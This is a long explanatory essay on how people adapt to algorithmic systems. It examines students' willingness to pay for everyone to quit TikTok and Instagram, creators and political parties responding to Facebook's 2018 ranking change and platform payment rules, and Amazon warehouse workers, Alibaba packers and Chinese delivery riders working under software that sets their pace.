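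They first asked each student how much she would need to be paid to quit alone. Next, they asked how much she would need if they had also asked all the other participating students at her university to quit for money. Finally, they asked whether she would like all participating students, including herself, to quit, and how much she would pay or need to be paid for this. They explained that the others would receive just enough to compensate them, so she would not have to worry about making them worse off.

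| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others have been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

When no money was on offer, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users chose to have everyone quit. Instagram users were split in a way the average doesn't show, as the median user would have needed $10 to agree. Students who didn't use the platforms would have paid even more than users to have others quit, on average $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people. This suggests the platforms affect people who don't use them, which is one sign of an environment.

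*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a summary for policymakers, describes how such a trap develops. The first people to join a platform usually like it. As more people join, staying out becomes more unpleasant, and eventually people join who would prefer that the platform didn't exist. Illich described a similar process with cars, in which each new road made it harder to live without a car. Among Instagram users who would prefer a world without Instagram, 76 per cent mentioned the fear of missing out when asked why they still used it. Among the equivalent group of TikTok users, 40 per cent mentioned this fear and a third mentioned addiction.

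The average user still wanted nearly $40 to quit, even after the researchers had asked everyone else to quit. A promise among friends to leave together might therefore fail, because each would be tempted to stay. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by breaking an agreement that would benefit everyone. They suggest that some students may enjoy being among the few who still know what is going on online.

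### How far to trust the figures

The students were putting a price on a mass deactivation that never happened. The researchers had said they would carry it out only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university, and they never recruited enough. They admitted in a 2024 draft that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of successful recruitment at 45 per cent on average, and those who thought it more likely were no less keen for everyone to quit.

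The sample is a more serious problem. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that only 57 per cent of those in the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those in the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. People who can't imagine a month without an app were probably more likely to refuse. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. The trap is therefore probably less common among students in general than the main figures suggest, though it still exists.

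The questions may also have exaggerated the contrast. Students could say they would pay for everyone to quit, but not that they would pay to quit alone, since anyone can delete an app for free. The researchers checked this by assuming that every student who needed no payment to quit alone would have paid $210 to do so. The average value of keeping access was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

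Some students might dislike technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. To test this, the researchers asked another group about map apps such as Google Maps. These students wanted to be paid for everyone to give up the apps, so the wording of the question doesn't automatically produce a negative value. But they also valued the apps less when the question was about everyone quitting. The drop was larger for Instagram, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies probably explains only part of the Instagram result.

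The measured size of the trap also depends on how the question is asked. Asked hypothetically, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, but 60 per cent chose a four-week shutdown of the app on campus. For Instagram, more users preferred a world without the app (57 per cent) than chose the shutdown (46 per cent). A month's break on campus differs from abolishing an app, but the reversal makes it hard to say which platform is the bigger trap.

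Students may also have been thinking about what they would do instead. In January 2025, when an American ban on TikTok seemed likely, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues asked 900 young TikTok users how much money they would need to give up another app if only they lost TikTok, and if everyone did. Users who imagined losing TikTok alone did not, on balance, value Snapchat, a messaging app, more than before. If everyone lost TikTok, however, the share who valued Snapchat more was 14.8 percentage points larger than the share who valued it less (*Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, 2025). An experiment in which individuals quit alone would not have detected this increase.

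At the University of Chicago, more than 800 students agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every ten minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. Some earlier studies of people quitting alone had found increases of only about one to four minutes. The study had no control group, and Bursztyn runs a company that supplied some of its data, which Gentzkow advises. But if the estimate is roughly right, students who left one platform together would spend most of the time they saved on another.

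## How do creators, publishers and politicians adapt to ranking?

People who make posts and videos also adapt to recommender systems, and they often have more at stake than viewers because they can lose their income if they misjudge the ranking. The best-documented case began in January 2018, when Facebook changed the ranking of its News Feed to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions".

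### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said research had shown that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends and family. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

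The company scored each post by the interaction it produced and ranked posts to maximize that interaction. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30. An angry comment could earn as much as a friendly one. Multipliers adjusted these points according to how the people were connected. Before multipliers, a photo with 200 likes earned 200 points, while a post with 50 likes and 20 substantial comments earned 650.

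Social News Desk's *Facebook’s News Feed Change and Your Newsroom* relayed Facebook's warning to publishers that pages whose posts drew few comments or reactions could lose the most. Social News Desk, which works with newsrooms, promised its clients strategies for building "meaningful social interactions".

That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying" had received 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about self-care and animals did poorly. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year, so he had an interest in getting the change reversed.

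Political parties told Facebook's researchers similar things. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook. Changing policies to gain publicity would be close to Winner's reverse adaptation, since a party is supposed to use publicity to promote its policies. However, Hagey and Horwitz give no example of a policy that changed.

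### Did politicians really become more negative?

The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and outside data only partly support it. In a Washington Post article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021), the analyst Dominik Batorski examined public posts by Polish parties. Negative posts seemed to spread more easily after 2018. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had apparently turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' fighting took place elsewhere.

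In *Are Campaigns Getting Uglier, and Who Is to Blame?*, Klinger, Koc-Michalska and Russmann (2023) compared more than 14,000 Facebook posts by parties in 12 countries. The parties campaigned more negatively in the 2019 European election than in 2014, but much besides Facebook's ranking had changed in between, including the arrival of large numbers of refugees in 2015. Baranowski, Kruschinski and colleagues (2023) also studied the 2019 campaign, and found that parties published fewer negative posts than positive or neutral ones, even though people shared the negative ones more. Attacking opponents was therefore widely rewarded, but many parties didn't take full advantage of this.

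Mukerjee, Yang and Peng (2023), in *Metrics in action*, followed 29 American news outlets from 2015 to 2019. They found that the engagement a topic received affected how much outlets later covered it, though some outlets responded much more than others.

Mostly non-political pages may have responded by posting less. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), Zaman, Couto and Garimella collected posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that about 1,100 Americans followed. In the year after the change, the political share of these posts was 15.5 per cent higher than expected from earlier trends, although the number of political posts hardly changed.

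Figures from Zaman and colleagues suggest that the pages published fewer non-political posts. They conclude that Facebook filtered such posts out, but they counted everything the pages published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone. Perhaps people who ran pages about recipes or pets gave up when their audience shrank. The estimate depends on a forecast of what would have happened without the change, and 2018 was also an election year in America.

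### What Facebook changed afterwards

Facebook's staff proposed several fixes. In spring 2020, the company reduced a boost it had given to health and civic posts that were likely to attract comments and shares as people passed them on. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend this change to other subjects if it would reduce engagement. Facebook also gradually lowered the value of an angry emoji from five points to zero by October 2020. A year later, the social media manager of Poland's far-right Confederation party said he hadn't noticed much difference.

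The parties complained that Facebook was rewarding them for attacking each other. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which were older than the company. That is surely right, but the parties' complaint was narrower. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, came closer to answering it when he said that people will find ways to exploit any system of this kind, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

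From 2021 Facebook went further and showed people less political content, partly by giving less weight to comments and shares on political posts. It reversed this policy in January 2025. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, found that reactions to posts by 40 American news organisations fell by about 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to pages run by shops, sports leagues and other non-news organisations rose. The news organisations still posted somewhat more often than before, perhaps because an extra post takes very little work.

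Italian politicians behaved differently. *A Pretty Blunt Approach* (Giglietto, 2026) examined 2.5 million Facebook posts by politicians and by fringe accounts, most of which attacked vaccines, the media and public institutions. The table compares January to September 2021 with January 2023 to March 2025.

| Accounts | Views per post | Posts per week | Total weekly views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-elected members of parliament | −72% | −26% | −80% |
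| Prominent politicians outside parliament | −57% | −41% | −75% |
| Fringe accounts | −24% | +62% | +14% |

Before Facebook's policy, the fringe accounts had about a third as many weekly views as the re-elected members of parliament, and afterwards they had nearly twice as many. They seem to have made up for smaller audiences by posting more, but Giglietto leaves open whether this was deliberate. After Facebook reversed the policy, they increased their posting again, to 140 per cent above the starting level, so they may have been expanding anyway.

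The members of parliament also had little chance to prepare. Their Facebook views began to fall in September 2021, ten months before Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that the policy applied worldwide. After Meta reversed the policy, views recovered to only 65 per cent of their original level.

### How creators work out the rules

BuzzFeed's chief executive could email Facebook, but most individual creators have to guess how a platform ranks their work. In *Playing the Visibility Game* (2019), Kelley Cotter studied online discussions among aspiring Instagram influencers, who treated visibility as a game with rules to discover. Some thought the way to win was to build real relationships with followers, while others were willing to simulate popularity, for example by trading likes and comments.

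In *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip* (2019), Sophie Bishop studied beauty video makers on YouTube and called the theories they shared about its ranking "algorithmic gossip". Pooling experience is a sensible response when a company keeps its rules secret, because a creator who sees only how her own videos did can't tell whether one failed because of its title, its subject or a change in the ranking.

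Advice about ranking has since become a genre. Urban (2026), in *Learning the algorithm*, analysed 179 YouTube videos about the site's algorithm and found that they commonly told creators they could achieve visibility by studying their statistics, adjusting their strategy and disciplining themselves. A creator who accepts this advice may blame herself when her audience shrinks, even if a decision by YouTube caused the drop.

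Shared theories can also seem to work for the wrong reason. Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* describes YouTubers who made longer videos because they believed the ranking favoured watch time, with 10 to 16 minutes as the "sweet spot". But videos once had to last at least ten minutes to carry extra ad breaks, so a creator who reached that length could earn more even if the ranking did not favour longer videos.

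Creators' beliefs about ranking can change their behaviour whether or not those beliefs are true. According to research cited in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), a study of how creators moderate comments, some creators believe that ranking systems favour provocative posts and even toxic comments. A creator who believes this has a reason to keep or answer abusive comments that she would otherwise delete.

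Creators also avoid words that they think will get their videos hidden. Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), a study of "algospeak", the coded language people use to get past moderation software. Common examples are "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex". Creators used these words because they thought the software ignored context and would hide harmless videos along with harmful ones.

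Some people use code words to break a platform's rules without being caught. But a teacher might say "seggs" instead of "sex" in a video about contraception because she expects the software to mistake it for a video that breaks the rules. Her viewers then have to learn the code, and people who search for "sex" may not find her.

### What happens when the rules change

Interviews can show what creators believe, but a sudden change in ranking or pay gives researchers a better chance to see what it causes.

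In 2022 Instagram began to promote videos over pictures. *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news* (Bauer and Soulié, 2025) covers more than 23,000 posts by 20 French newspapers and magazines from before and after the change. Likes and comments on video posts rose by 45 per cent relative to picture posts. The outlets increased the share of posts with videos by only 5 per cent on average, and made their videos shorter.

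After users protested under the slogan "Make Instagram Instagram again", Instagram promised in July to reconsider. The outlets made their largest shift to video only after that, probably because they needed time to learn. The change affected all of them at once, so other reasons for making videos, such as TikTok's popularity, may have contributed to the increase.

Pay can affect what creators make as much as ranking does. In February 2018, after advertisers had boycotted YouTube over hateful videos, the company stopped sharing advertising revenue with channels that had fewer than 1,000 subscribers or too little viewing time. *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) compared German creators just below the subscriber threshold with those just above it. The two groups should have been very similar, so any later difference was probably due to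 the rule. Creators who lost their share of the revenue uploaded less often, and their videos were of lower quality and less varied.

Most of the affected creators can't have lost much money. YouTube said 99 per cent of the affected channels had earned less than $100 in the previous year, Business Insider reported. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues think some creators also minded losing their status as YouTube partners.

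Attention can be a reward too. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analysed an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks, Twitter ranked the tweets of a randomly chosen group higher than it normally would. Extra engagement led people to write more tweets and spend more time on the site. Each extra like, reply or retweet added only 8.4 seconds over the following two weeks for the average user, but more than two minutes for the most responsive 1 per cent.

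Going viral increases how much people post far more than one additional like does. Srinivasan (2023) studied two billion Reddit posts and a sample from TikTok, and found that people more than doubled their output for a month after one of their posts went viral.

Mummalaneni and colleagues suggest that platforms could direct extra attention to the people who respond to it most. This would probably increase activity, but platforms would then be choosing whose posts to promote partly by how strongly each person reacts to praise.

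### When creators compete for the same audience

These studies measure how creators respond to a platform, but creators also respond to each other. Suppose 60 per cent of viewers want comedy and 40 per cent want gardening. Two creators each choose one of these audiences, and split it equally if they choose the same one. If both choose comedy, they get 30 per cent each. One of them could get 40 per cent by switching to gardening, so the creators choose different audiences and every viewer has something to watch.

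Suppose 70 viewers want comedy videos and 30 want gardening videos. If two creators both make comedy and split its audience evenly, each gets 35 viewers. Neither will switch to gardening for 30 viewers, so nobody makes gardening videos, although almost a third of viewers want them.

With two creators, one of them serves the smaller audience only if its share, s, is greater than half of the larger audience's share, (1 − s)/2, so s must be more than a third. With three creators, s needs to exceed only a quarter, and with 99 creators only 1 per cent. This helps explain why a platform with millions of creators has videos on subjects that no television channel would cover.

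The outcome also depends on how much creators earn per viewer. Suppose 70 viewers want comedy and 30 want gardening, and the two comedians compete so hard that each shows fewer ads and earns a fifth less per viewer. Each comedian's 35 viewers then bring in only as much as 28 would without that competition, so one comedian switches to gardening to earn the full amount from 30 viewers.

In *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, Kerkhof (2024) studied how more than 15,000 German YouTubers responded to a tool for inserting ad breaks, which YouTube launched in November 2015 for videos of ten minutes or longer. When they could show more ads per video, they seem to have cut the mainstream share of their content by about 20 percentage points and moved into niches. Kerkhof thinks they were avoiding competition, because viewers who dislike ads can easily switch to a similar channel with fewer of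 them.

Researchers have built more realistic versions of this game. In a 2018 paper, Omer Ben-Porat and Moshe Tennenholtz showed that if a platform always shows each viewer the closest match, creators may never settle on what to make, because someone can always gain by changing topic. They proposed a partly random rule under which creators do settle. Jiri Hron and colleagues later found that seemingly minor choices in how the software represents people's tastes can affect whether creators settle and what they make.

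In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022), Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues model creators who choose both the type and the quality of their work. They show when creators specialise, and that specialising can weaken competition and so let creators make a profit. Viewers with unusual tastes may therefore get something made for them, but its creator has less reason to improve it.

A platform can also use its ranking to influence what creators make. Adapting an example from *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), suppose the platform shows the gardening videos to people who are only mildly interested in gardening, and for whom they aren't really worth watching. The larger audience encourages the creator to make better videos, which benefits keen gardeners. Recommendations that seem badly matched to one viewer may therefore lead to better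 videos for another.

### Did streaming shorten song introductions?

People often say that musicians have adapted to streaming by starting the singing sooner. This is plausible because Spotify pays for a play only if the listener stays for at least 30 seconds, and a listener can skip a slow opening with one tap.

Song introductions became shorter, but streaming can't have started the trend. In *Drawing Listener Attention in Popular Music* (2018), Hubert Léveillé Gauvin studied 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015 and found that the average introduction fell from more than 20 seconds to about five. The decline took place over three decades, and Spotify didn't open in the United States until 2011. Before then, listeners could already skip songs on CD players, and they had been able to change stations on car radios for much longer.

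Streaming may still have kept the trend going or sped it up. Testing this would require checking whether introductions shortened faster after streaming arrived than before, preferably by comparing countries or genres that adopted it at different times.

### Incomes that depend on someone else's rules

Ranked feeds have given many people an audience and an income they would have struggled to get otherwise. YouTube now shares revenue with more than three million creators, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Doubles Eligibility Requirements For Creator Monetization*. Small political parties can benefit too. Poland's Confederation party formed in late 2018 and won 7 per cent of the vote a year later, a result its social media manager credited mostly to Facebook.

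But a platform can also change its terms. From February 2027, creators will have to keep attracting at least 10 million views every 90 days to receive a share of revenue from Shorts, YouTube's short videos. Until now, a channel could qualify for the programme with that many views but didn't have to maintain them. PPC Land points out that a channel posting three Shorts a week can swing between 4 million and 30 million views from one quarter to the next without any change in its work. Its Shorts revenue could therefore stop and start for reasons outside its owner's control, although it would still earn money from longer videos.

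X, formerly Twitter, has changed its payment terms several times since it began sharing revenue with creators about three years ago. Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian creators are turning to rage-bait to cash in on X* describes people posting deliberately annoying messages because payment depended on getting millions of views from verified users. PPC Land reported that X later began to pay only for views by subscribers in their home feeds. In April 2026, X reduced payments for clickbait, which TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) argues X's own payment rules had encouraged. By August it was winding down the programme and planned to relaunch it for creators of original work (The Desk, *X.com to revamp revenue-sharing program for content creators*, 2026).

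As with the lender that raised its threshold to stop gaming, each new rule also applies to people who never exploited the old one.

Some creators protect themselves by finding another source of income. Andres, Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues (2026), in *Staying for Discovery, Monetizing Elsewhere*, studied about 8,400 video creators on Patreon, a site where fans pay a regular subscription. After YouTube tightened its rules on advertising, creators with YouTube channels produced more content for paying members. They also gained paying members and subscription income at a faster monthly rate than similar creators without a known YouTube channel, a difference of about 9 per cent.

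YouTube creators who gained a second income didn't give away less work for free. The extra income made them less vulnerable to YouTube's payment rules, but they still relied on the platform to find new fans, and its ranking largely determined who discovered them.

### Competing with AI-generated work

Creators now compete for space in feeds with people who can generate pictures and videos in large numbers. There is little direct evidence yet on how this changes what creators make, but there is some on where they choose to work. A study summarised by NYU Stern compared two Chinese art platforms, one that introduced an AI image generator and one that banned AI-generated art. Creators became less active on the first and more active on the second. They worried most about being replaced, poor-quality work and copyright.

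They were responding to a company's announced policy, so the study can't show how much they would have changed if AI-generated work had simply become more common. Moving to another platform is also easier for someone who draws for pleasure than for someone whose paying audience is on YouTube.

The Daily Dot's *The era of copy-paste creators is over* reports that YouTube tightened its payment rules against "inauthentic" content. The change may discourage people who upload generated videos for money, but because it isn't a ban, it won't stop anyone who has another reason to make them, such as selling a product or promoting a party.

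Creators could also look for a niche, but the competition game suggests this may not help for long. In the earlier example with audiences of 70 and 30, two human comedians have 35 viewers each. If two AI-run channels that viewers like equally well also make comedy, each of the four gets 17.5 viewers, so one will switch to gardening and get 30. The other three then get about 23 each. A human creator may need months to learn enough about gardening to switch, whereas the owner of an AI-run channel could do it in an afternoon.

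## How do warehouse workers and drivers adapt to software that directs their work?

Creators who dislike a platform's new ranking system can keep making the same videos for a smaller audience. Warehouse workers have less choice, because software assigns their tasks and flags the slowest workers to a manager. Couriers and ride-hailing drivers can usually at least decide when to work.

### How software assigns and times a task

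Suppose a customer orders a kettle from an Amazon warehouse that uses robots. Software chooses a tall shelving unit that holds kettles, and a low robot carries it to a worker called a picker. She scanned her badge at the start of her shift, so the software can link each scan to her. Her screen shows her what to take. She finds the kettle, scans it and puts it in a bin for a packer. The scan confirms that she took the right item and restarts a timer.

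Amazon's managers get three main numbers from these scans, according to *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. A worker's rate is the number of items she handles per hour. Her takt time is the number of seconds between scans. Her idle time is the time she spends not scanning, except when her manager accepts her reason.

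Workers told the committee that Amazon expected up to 450 items an hour for picking and 600 packages an hour, or one every six seconds, for one kind of packing. Another worker had to average no more than 13 seconds between scans, and the timer kept running when he stretched, went to the toilet or dealt with a faulty machine.

One employee had 48 minutes of idle time in a morning and explained that it came from several trips to the toilet. The manager allowed 14 minutes for walking there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34. Some workers now keep their own records because a manager may ask about an idle period days or weeks later. One runs a timer on a watch, and another carries a notebook.

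Amazon also compares each worker's weekly rate with those of others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5 per cent may get a warning, and repeated warnings lead to dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that it dismisses very few people this way. The company denies that it sets quotas. In its published reply, Amazon says that its expectations follow what each site's workers really get done from week to week, with an allowance for the season, and that it therefore asks only for what the vast majority already manage.

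Basing the expected rate on workers' average speed creates a feedback loop. Suppose the five slowest of 100 pickers are at risk of a warning, so they speed up and overtake five others. Those five are now the slowest, although they work as fast as before. If they speed up too, the average rises, and so does the next week's expected rate. Everyone can end up working harder while five people remain at risk. Amazon may well be right that most people can meet the standard in any given week, but the standard could still rise from year to year. Checking whether it has would require several years of rates from the same building.

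### What the scanner leaves out

Scanners record only part of the work. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 Amazon workers and two years of research in their online communities. Pickers and packers scan every item, but people who restock workstations or clear away empty bins scan nothing. One worker who trains new colleagues said the computer would show her doing nothing if she didn't enter a code to explain the gap.

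Even workers whose job is scanning items may not know how the software scores their work. Miszczyński interviewed 85 workers at an Amazon warehouse near Poznań, Poland, in 2017. *Technological Transparency in the Workplace* (Miszczyński and Klimek, 2023) reports that many knew items counted differently towards their scores, but not how much the item in their hands counted. Workers said their line managers couldn't explain it either. One woman said she asked her team leader for her current score when, for example, she had to pick up ten one-kilo cans of cat food, because she couldn't tell how they would affect it.

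Delays that workers couldn't prevent also lowered their scores. If a product was missing from a drawer of contact lenses, the picker had to scan every packet in the drawer to prove it, which took about 15 minutes. Packers and others could wait up to half an hour for late goods while their scores fell. Managers knew about such delays but were under pressure to meet their own targets.

In America, some junior managers told a Senate committee that they had to speak to their slowest workers on every shift, and that their own superiors checked that they did. On one of their electronic checklists, managers record whether a worker takes less than a second to read the screen. When Amazon paused warnings for slow work in 2020, managers issued more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety instead.

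### When the shelf comes to the worker

In a warehouse without robots, a picker walks the aisles with a cart, lifts heavy goods and learns where things are. When robots bring the shelves to her, she no longer has to do most of the walking or know the building. She stands at one workstation and repeats a small set of movements, and the robots largely determine how soon she can start on the next item.

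Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, surveyed more than 1,500 hourly workers who did the same work in 16 warehouses belonging to one American retailer. Some warehouses used robots, some used conveyor belts and some used hand-pulled carts. Workers in the robotic warehouses were less satisfied than those with carts. They had less say in decisions, used their skills less and felt less supported by colleagues and supervisors. They were also more worried about losing their jobs and more inclined to leave. Their answers were similar to those of workers with conveyor belts.

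Because everyone had the same employer, differences between companies can't explain the result. But the retailer decided which buildings got robots, and those buildings may have differed in other ways. Robots and conveyor belts had similar results, and a conveyor belt has little or no algorithm, so much of the dissatisfaction probably comes from standing in one place while a machine sets the pace.

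### Does the pace injure people?

In 2023, Amazon's American warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with an average of 4.8 for all warehouses. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, which averaged 5.4, and says this is fair because the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 employees on average. But the Senate HELP Committee points out that Amazon ran 168 of the country's 255 warehouses of that size, so most of the warehouses in the comparison group were Amazon's own.

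Amazon also says that its injury rate fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster. The fall is real, but 2019 was an unusually bad year, and measured from 2017 the fall is only about 10 per cent. Amazon attributes its faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, not to people working faster. If so, the figures are little help in judging whether a picker who works faster is more likely to get hurt.

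In March 2020, Amazon stopped monitoring work rates, paused warnings for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. Injuries in its warehouses fell to 40 per cent below their 2019 level in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, and the company set up an internal study, Project Soteria, to find out why. The team analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees and concluded that the pause in warnings and the extra time off had both helped. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slow work.

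The team asked to keep the pause in warnings while it continued its research, and to test more flexible time off at a few sites. Amazon's leaders refused and asked for proposals that wouldn't slow the work down. The researchers then calculated that pickers could handle 341 items an hour instead of 282 without more injuries. Among other changes, this would have required full staffing and over 600 per cent more unpaid time off. It would also have required many more warnings, which the same study had linked to injuries.

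In 2022 a second internal team, Core AI, checked Soteria's work and reached the opposite conclusion, that people who worked faster were injured less. The team suggested that some workers are both slower and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". Amazon considers Soteria discredited and says it never used the study. It also cites a judge in Washington state who heard six weeks of testimony and ruled that the state's regulator had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous.

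Existing injuries could help explain both teams' results. A worker whose shoulder has started to hurt will slow down, may get a warning for it, and may report the injury later. Her case would lead Soteria to link injuries to warnings and Core AI to link them to slow work. Core AI acknowledged that it couldn't follow individuals over time and that some people may have been slow because they were already injured. It also had no data on how fast Amazon expected people to work.

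Soteria had proposed an experiment that could have settled much of this. It would have added 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelf arrived, giving pickers short rests throughout the day. Core AI advised against the trial, and Amazon dropped it. In a smaller trial at a Washington warehouse in 2021, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job, and injuries to muscles and joints fell by half. Their picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 items an hour at first, but by the end it was higher than before the trial. The trial covered one building for about three months, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that making work safer does not always make it slower.

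The committee's interviews are less useful for measuring risk. Nearly 500 of more than 700,000 workers responded to its invitation to come forward, and injured workers were probably much more likely to do so. But their accounts help explain how pace could cause injuries. Several said they skipped ladders or lifted heavy boxes without help because following the safety rules would have made them too slow.

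### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

Robots could make a warehouse safer by doing the heavy lifting and more dangerous by speeding up the work left to people. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found evidence of both. Robotic warehouses had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries than conventional ones, but 77 per cent more non-severe injuries. The study covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

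Severe injuries are those that caused a worker to miss work, such as a broken bone. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive strain, which often lead to lighter duties but not to days off. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) also reports that non-severe injuries rose most in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, which supports the researchers' view that the faster pace is partly to blame. Workers' online posts described robotic warehouses as less exhausting but said that pickers there sometimes had to work two to three times as fast.

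Whether the two percentages mean more or fewer injuries in total depends on how common each kind was before robots. If a conventional warehouse had 100 severe and 100 non-severe injuries, the robotic equivalent would have 60 and 177, which is 37 more in total. If it had 100 severe and 40 non-severe injuries, the robotic equivalent would have 60 and about 71, which is about 9 fewer.

An earlier investigation by the news organisation Reveal seems to contradict the study. As Engadget reported, Reveal found that serious injuries were 50 per cent more common in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its other warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Both findings could be right if Reveal counted injuries that led to lighter duties as serious. Reveal also simply compared the two kinds of warehouse, which may differ in size, age and the goods they handle.

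Amazon says that injuries causing lost workdays fell by 75 per cent between 2019 and 2023, while all recorded injuries fell by 28 per cent. A company that judged its robots only by lost workdays would miss most of the harm Burtch and colleagues found. It could also reduce lost workdays by giving injured people lighter work instead of time off.

### When packers overrule the software

Workers sometimes ignore the software because they know better. Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied this at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2021). Alibaba's software is designed to waste as little space as possible, and it specifies which box to use, which items to put in it and in what order. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, but doing so slowed packing overall.

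Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers choose a larger box than the software assigns. Suppose the software assigns a teapot, a towel and a picture frame to a small box. The packer may see that the teapot's packaging is bulkier than the software's records show, so the items will not fit. The researchers call this an information deviation, and the packer's solution is better than the software's. Or the items may fit only if she stands the frame on its edge and folds the towel around the teapot. If she uses a larger box because she can't find that arrangement or doesn't want to spend time on it, the researchers call this a complexity deviation.

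A worker may lose time trying the small box before fetching a larger one. Researchers therefore trained a program to predict which packages Alibaba's workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. Among the flagged packages, the new software reduced the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent and cut average packing time by 4.5 per cent. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the method could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

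This is good evidence that software can work better when engineers treat departures from it as information instead of disobedience. But the program only predicted whether packers would switch, so it made the same allowance for a packer's knowledge as for her impatience. The packers influenced the software without being asked, and Alibaba had a reason to accommodate them because doing so saved time. The company would not have had the same reason to accommodate a habit that protected a packer's back but slowed her down.

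### Delivery riders and the shrinking time limit

Alibaba's software became easier for workers to follow once it took account of what they did. In China, food delivery workers' behaviour may have made the software that directs them stricter.

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu published an investigation titled, in translation, *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*. Meituan and Ele.me dominated China's food delivery business. Their software gave every order a time limit, and a rider who missed it could lose pay. Riders told the magazine that they sped, ran red lights and rode against traffic to arrive on time. The companies then used data from these fast trips to estimate how long deliveries took, and the limits became shorter.

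Suppose a delivery takes a careful rider 40 minutes, which is also the time limit. To be safe from a penalty, riders break a few traffic rules and finish in 36. The company sets the next limit two minutes above the average, at 38. Riders again aim to be four minutes early and finish in 34, so the next limit is 36. The limit falls by two minutes every round until riders can't go any faster, much as predictions in the video example kept rising when viewers responded strongly enough. If all riders obeyed the traffic lights, the data would show that they need 40 minutes. But a rider who obeys them alone will be late and barely change the average.

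In the magazine Renwu, a former manager of a Meituan delivery station recalled that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. The magazine also reported that the average delivery across the industry took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016.

These figures show that deliveries got faster, but not how much of the change came from riders breaking the rules. Better routes, more riders and more restaurants near customers would also have shortened trips. The delivery time limits come from one man's memory, and the companies may have shortened them simply to compete. Renwu cited police data showing that a delivery rider was killed or injured every two and a half days in Shanghai in the first half of 2017, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many riders there were and how far they rode.

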